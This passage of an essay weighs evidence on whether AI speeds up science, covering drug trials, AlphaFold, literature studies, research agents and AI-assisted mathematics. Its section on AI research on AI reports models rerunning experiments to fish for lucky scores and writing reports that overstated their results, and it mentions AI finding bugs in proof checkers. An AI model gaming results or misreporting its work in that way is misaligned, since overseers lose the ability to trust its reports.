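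Several other programmes have failed in mid-stage trials, as drug candidates often do. BenevolentAI's eczema cream didn't work in a phase II trial in 2023. In 2025 Recursion abandoned a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain when longer follow-up didn't confirm the early signs of benefit. No drug that companies commonly describe as AI-designed had won approval by the end of 2025.

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of how such drugs do in trials. By the end of 2023, 24 had completed phase I, and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded. Of the 10 that had completed phase II, 4 (40%) had succeeded. Paul's figures for ordinary drugs were 54% in phase I and 34% in phase II.

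If the phase I rate held and nothing else changed, companies would need to start trials of about five drugs for each approval instead of nearly nine. By Paul's figures, this would save around $157 million per approved drug, or 18%. But the rate is based on 24 drugs, which may not be typical because they came from young companies and many were aimed at well-known targets.

The phase II result matters more. With only ten drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, a range too wide to show whether AI has made any difference. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 34% one with reasonable confidence would take about 70 completed programmes. The record so far is consistent with AI helping chemists make better molecules sooner, but it doesn't yet show that AI makes them better at predicting what will work in patients.

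AlphaFold 2 wouldn't be expected to help much with that. Trevor Henderson points out in Drug Discovery News that even for designing molecules, its usefulness depends heavily on the target and the question.

### AI across the sciences

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI's effect on science as a whole in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, from older statistical learning methods to chatbots, and found that 0.75% did. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

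Much of this difference probably comes from who uses AI. The same problem inflated the figure for newcomers to the Kinect. Suppose every paper has a 1% chance of using AI, whoever writes it. Somebody with 30 papers then has a 26% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 3% for somebody with three papers. AI users would look far more productive even if AI had done nothing for them. Hao and colleagues report that the advantage remains among scientists with similar early careers, which helps, but people who start out alike can still have very different careers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared the same researchers before and after they took up AlphaFold 2, and found that they published only 2.5% more papers. AlphaFold 2 is just one tool, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of the threefold figure.

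Hao and colleagues also argue that AI narrows science. They used a program to place papers in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how much of that space a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.6% less than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. They also found 22% less engagement between scientists in follow-on work, and they conclude that AI draws researchers to established problems with plenty of data.

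This doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so even a clearly narrower set of AI papers would hardly change the overall range. Papers that share any method probably cover a narrower range than papers that don't. Papers based on X-ray diffraction would presumably look narrow too, although the technique opened up whole fields.

AlphaFold 2 seems to have broadened, rather than narrowed, the work of biologists who use protein structures. Sun and colleagues suggest that a tool's effect depends on where it adds the most information. Molecular replacement with experimental structures helps only with proteins that resemble solved ones, so researchers who rely on it have a reason to study familiar proteins. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of many unfamiliar proteins well, and biologists previously had the least information about those.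 A tool that works only where data is plentiful would be more likely to narrow a field.

More recent studies of the whole literature also disagree. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared AI papers with others in a sample of over a million. It scored each paper's creativity by combining its novelty with the citations it received. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to score in the top tenth, a large difference given that the average chance is 10%. Researchers who applied existing AI models mostly combined known ideas in new ways. Those who adapted a model to their own problem more often introduced new concepts, which the study identified by looking for new phrases.

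Citations are a doubtful sign of creativity in AI research, because AI is fashionable. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) examined 227 million works in *When AI Meets Science*. They also found that AI research attracts more citations, but they call the advantage unwarranted. In their data, AI research is concentrated in relatively few topics and relies on computer science and conventional statistics. Journals have retracted AI papers at substantially higher rates than other papers, except in computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering.

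The higher retraction rate has several possible explanations. Researchers who are new to AI methods may make more mistakes. Dishonest authors may find it easier to produce papers with AI, or may choose it as a subject because journals want it. Computer science, where researchers know the methods best, shows no difference in retraction rates, which fits the first explanation slightly better than the others. Castro-Torres and colleagues recommend more open data and methods, which would make both mistakes and fraud easier to find.

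## In what ways does AI differ from earlier instruments, and do the differences matter?

AlphaFold 2 and the AI weather models each do one task, much as a diffraction apparatus does, so their record unsurprisingly resembles that of earlier instruments. Many of the AI systems that scientists used in 2026 were agents, which are more general. An agent is a language model that receives a goal, plans the steps towards it and runs other software along the way. People who expect agents to speed up science more than any earlier instrument usually point to four differences: agents do some of the reasoning, one system can do many steps, new versions spread in months, and AI may help to invent further instruments.

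### Working out what the results mean

People mostly had to interpret what earlier instruments showed them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent did some of this work. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London took most of a decade to find out how resistance to antibiotics passes between certain superbugs. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The top one matched his team's finding that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

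Half of the idea was already in print, because Penadés's group had reported in 2023 that the pieces of DNA involved take tails from viruses. The team also spent much of the decade on experiments to prove the explanation, and Co-Scientist did none of those. It could still have saved them years by suggesting the right experiments at the start.

In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. This is weak evidence, because if two of the five drugs work and the picks are random, both will be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Also, most drugs that look promising in cells later fail in patients.

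The history of the microscope gives a rough idea of how much time better reasoning can save. Davaine saw the anthrax rods in 1850 and named them as the cause of the disease in 1863, two years after the work by Pasteur that changed his mind. Someone who drew the same conclusion as soon as Pasteur's work appeared could have saved those two years. To save the other eleven, someone would have had to realize in 1850 that the rods were worth testing properly, and then persuade a laboratory to test them.

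AI companies sometimes present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like the microscope, as MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports. On 23 September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. Critics reply that new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing set of tools. Pushmeet Kohli (2026), although he runs Google DeepMind's science programme, is closer to the critics in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, where he calls AI the latest instrument in a line that includes the telescope and the microscope. Who gets the credit does not affect the speed of research, which depends on how many steps still have to wait for a person or an experiment.

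### More steps and more fields

Kohli points out that few people are experts in both genomics and high-energy physics, whereas one AI model can draw on both. But statistics and computers also spread to almost every field, so this kind of generality isn't new.

A newer difference is that one AI system can carry out several research steps in a row. Biologists used to need a separate program for each new task, and most scientists have little training in programming. Google DeepMind reports that biologists can now ask an agent in plain English to merge three datasets or build a tool for exploring the results, and have usable code within minutes. This matters because the gain from a tool depends mainly on how much of the work it covers.

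However, errors build up over a chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the work on Co-Scientist, says that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report, and finding it may take an expert. AI models also lack much of the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, such as how to coax a difficult cell line into growing. Google DeepMind expects scientists to pass some of this on through short text files of instructions.

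### How fast it spreads

Scientists can use a new AI model without having to grind a lens or build a synchrotron. Kohli reports that more than three million scientists in 190 countries have used the AlphaFold database, and weather services put AI models into daily operation about two years after the first good ones appeared.

Some earlier instruments spread as quickly as AI. Röntgen announced X-rays at the end of 1895, and within weeks doctors in several countries were using them to look for broken bones and bullets, because many laboratories already owned suitable tubes. X-rays did not reveal the first structure of a protein until more than sixty years later. AI also arrived less suddenly than it seems. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) reports nearly exponential growth of AI models in science for well over a decade, in almost every field.

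People usually need longer to reorganise their work around a tool than to get it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came in the late 1990s, after companies had redesigned their work. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman expects universities to repeat this pattern or do worse. He cites a study in which about 90% of firms said AI had made no measurable difference to their productivity over three years. For most of that time the models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the study is better evidence of past delay than of what agents can do now.

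### Inventing the next instrument

If new tools cause many discoveries, AI might contribute most by helping people invent tools. Evans drew this lesson in *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a *Nature* review of Krauss's book.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, had already made a bolder version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, often a broad tool or technique such as genome sequencing, better microscopes or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times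 as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

Amodei gives several reasons to think talent limits the rate of these discoveries. A few researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many began as small projects that few people believed in. Most don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

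Krauss's cheap prototypes are consistent with the point about small projects, but both arguments leave out the small projects that failed. Repeated success may also come from working in a strong laboratory.

CRISPR, Amodei's main example of a late discovery, only partly supports his case. He writes that researchers had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. But in 1987 they had seen only some odd repeated DNA. They recognised it as a defence against viruses in the mid-2000s, once they had enough viral DNA sequences to find matches. Nobody, however intelligent, could have found those matches before the viruses were sequenced. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published the editing tool in 2012, so cleverer researchers might have saved perhaps five of the 25 years.

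The history of crystallography supports his argument better. Perutz began work on haemoglobin in 1937 and found out how to get the phases in 1953, a year before he published the method. During those 16 years he lacked a method more than equipment, and a better chemist or an AI might have suggested using mercury atoms much sooner. But synchrotrons took thousands of people many years to build, regardless of who had the idea.

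A tenfold speedup in progress also requires more than making broad discoveries ten times as often. Suppose broad discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace. Total progress is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times as fast. To reach ten, the work that follows from the new tools has to speed up too. Amodei thinks it mostly would. But when sequencing became cheap, the follow-up work clearly did not keep pace.

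Amodei himself lists limits that intelligence can't simply remove. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable, people and laws restrict what researchers may do, and physics sets limits of its own. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year. He expects AI to find ways around some of the limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that better predict what will happen in patients.

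He also thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect the benefit. A drug with a large effect could go from start to finish in about a year. He may well be right, but then the hard part is finding such drugs, and trials have not yet shown that AI is better than chemists at predicting what will help patients.

AI systems have started to design instruments. Physics World reports that one system found new ways to arrange optical parts to produce entangled quantum states. Simulations confirmed the designs, but nobody has built them yet. Krauss's inventors also had practical experience that a model lacks. Tiselius and Ruska knew what needed fixing because they had both run into the limits of existing instruments.

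### Waiting for the laboratory

Blekhman thinks AI mostly speeds up steps that were not holding biomedical research back. A grant application can fail, and a successful one takes 12 to 18 months to be awarded. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and in studies of some diseases the mice then have to grow old. Ethics approvals, contracts between universities and peer review add further delays.

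His best example is Capable, a start-up in San Francisco that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To get the time down, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its experiments in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

Capable's example also shows that some of these delays can be shortened. Nobody can change the two years a mouse takes to grow old, but a funder could decide on a grant in four weeks, as Blekhman proposes. His list is a good guide to what will slow AI down if institutions stay as they are. AI may even lengthen some delays. Google DeepMind reports that scientists are using AI to write more papers and grant applications, which makes it harder for reviewers to find the important ones.

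Google DeepMind sells AI agents, but it largely agrees with Blekhman about the bottleneck. It says agents now produce plenty of ideas fairly cheaply, but testing them is still slow and expensive, and this gap is growing in most fields. Automated laboratories could help, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of them. But they are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cells grow faster.

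Materials science already has a large backlog of untested ideas. DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 should be stable. Kohli writes that his team estimated this as 800 years of scientific progress in a day. According to Xinhua's *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026), experiments have confirmed fewer than 0.2% of the predictions. That is fewer than 4,400 crystals, or fewer than 760 if the percentage refers to the stable ones. The low figure doesn't mean the predictions are wrong, since nobody has tried to make most of these materials. But the 800-year estimate measures candidates, much like the half a million compounds in the barnacle laboratory's dishes.

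Kohli says AI tools such as RFdiffusion can now generate thousands of candidate proteins and test them on a computer. If, say, one candidate in ten binds to its target, a laboratory that makes and tests 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that binds. A laboratory can do this quickly, but finding out whether such a protein helps a patient still takes years.

When there are more ideas than can be tested, the AI's ranking determines which ones are. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggested an easy way to check the ranking: include two or three low-ranked candidates in every batch and compare their success rate with that of the higher-ranked ones. The same reader noticed that a laboratory had changed an experiment proposed by Robin, a research agent from the non-profit FutureHouse. Robin had suggested cells taken directly from the eye, but the laboratory used a standard cell line because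 it was quicker and easier to get.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this almost free checking with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. In 2026, AI achieved much more in mathematics than in biology, as we would expect if testing is what limits it in biology.

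On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean.

Volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct and describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people then compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different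 programming languages accepted every step.

AI had already done well on smaller research problems. In February mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, with ten problems they had kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. Google DeepMind reports that its agent Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result. Aletheia can also work on mathematics that nobody has yet put into a formal language like Lean. One part writes a proof, and another checks it in ordinary language and sends it back for revision if it finds flaws.

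OpenAI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. In October OpenAI released 377 further results. Most came from a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude through months of work (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

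Proofs could be checked easily only after years of preparation. Volunteers had been building Mathlib since 2017. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in the proof checkers themselves. Breitner and others responded by writing more checkers, including some that they had mathematically proved correct. One of these was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

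The bottleneck in mathematics is now moving from finding and checking proofs to understanding them. Torres reports that ordinary written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind has warned of "proof indigestion". A proof that nobody understands is still useful, because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on an assumption. But mathematicians can't use the proof's methods on other problems until somebody understands them.

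Results are easier to check in mathematics than in biology, but mathematicians also need no equipment, and agents can do every step of a proof on a computer. Comparing the two fields therefore doesn't show that easy checking is the only thing biology lacks. Studying a field that works entirely on computers but has results that are hard to test would help separate the two explanations.

### AI research on AI

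Research on AI models fits that description fairly well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a better way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recently published training method that the models had never seen.

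GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much slower its method was. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports made the results look better and more original than they were, so people had to check everything.

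Lean would have rejected a false proof, but an agent that makes enough attempts at a noisy experiment can get a good result by chance. This supports the view that good tests matter, not just whether the work is done on a computer. The evidence comes from one task, though, and Epoch chose a method that had succeeded. Most ideas that human researchers try also fail, and many teams given the same 3,000 hours would probably have fallen short.

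Newer models did better on Epoch's task, partly because they had already learned the published method, but they didn't fully solve it. Owen and Bye nevertheless call progress exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that the abilities are becoming harder to measure.

The companies describe larger effects on their own work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, and OpenAI says the amount of text its models produce per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. The amount of text, like a count of papers, measures activity. The few decisions Anthropic still leaves to people may be the ones that matter most, which would make its figure less impressive.

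### Forecasters expected too little

A long record of slow instruments could make people too confident that AI will be slow too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI researchers did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

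Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He wrongly expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, though earlier software made that expectation reasonable.

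Most of the forecasts Todd scored were about AI itself, such as test scores and company revenue. Forecasters did well on the wider economy, where most expected no large effect on employment or output by now. Predictions about the genome project went wrong in a similar way, and they show that people can underestimate a tool while overestimating what will follow from it. Sequencing became cheaper much faster than the trend in computer chips suggested, while gene-based medicines for common diseases arrived later than Francis Collins had hoped.

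Faster progress in AI would speed up other sciences mainly by letting AI do more of their steps, or do them well enough that researchers can skip a later test. In mathematics this happened within months. It will take longer to see whether it happens in medicine. If a drug project started in March 2025, when Todd published his first forecasts, and moved as fast as Insilico's search for rentosertib, it would need about 18 months to find a molecule and another year for safety tests. It would reach its first human volunteers in the autumn of 2027.
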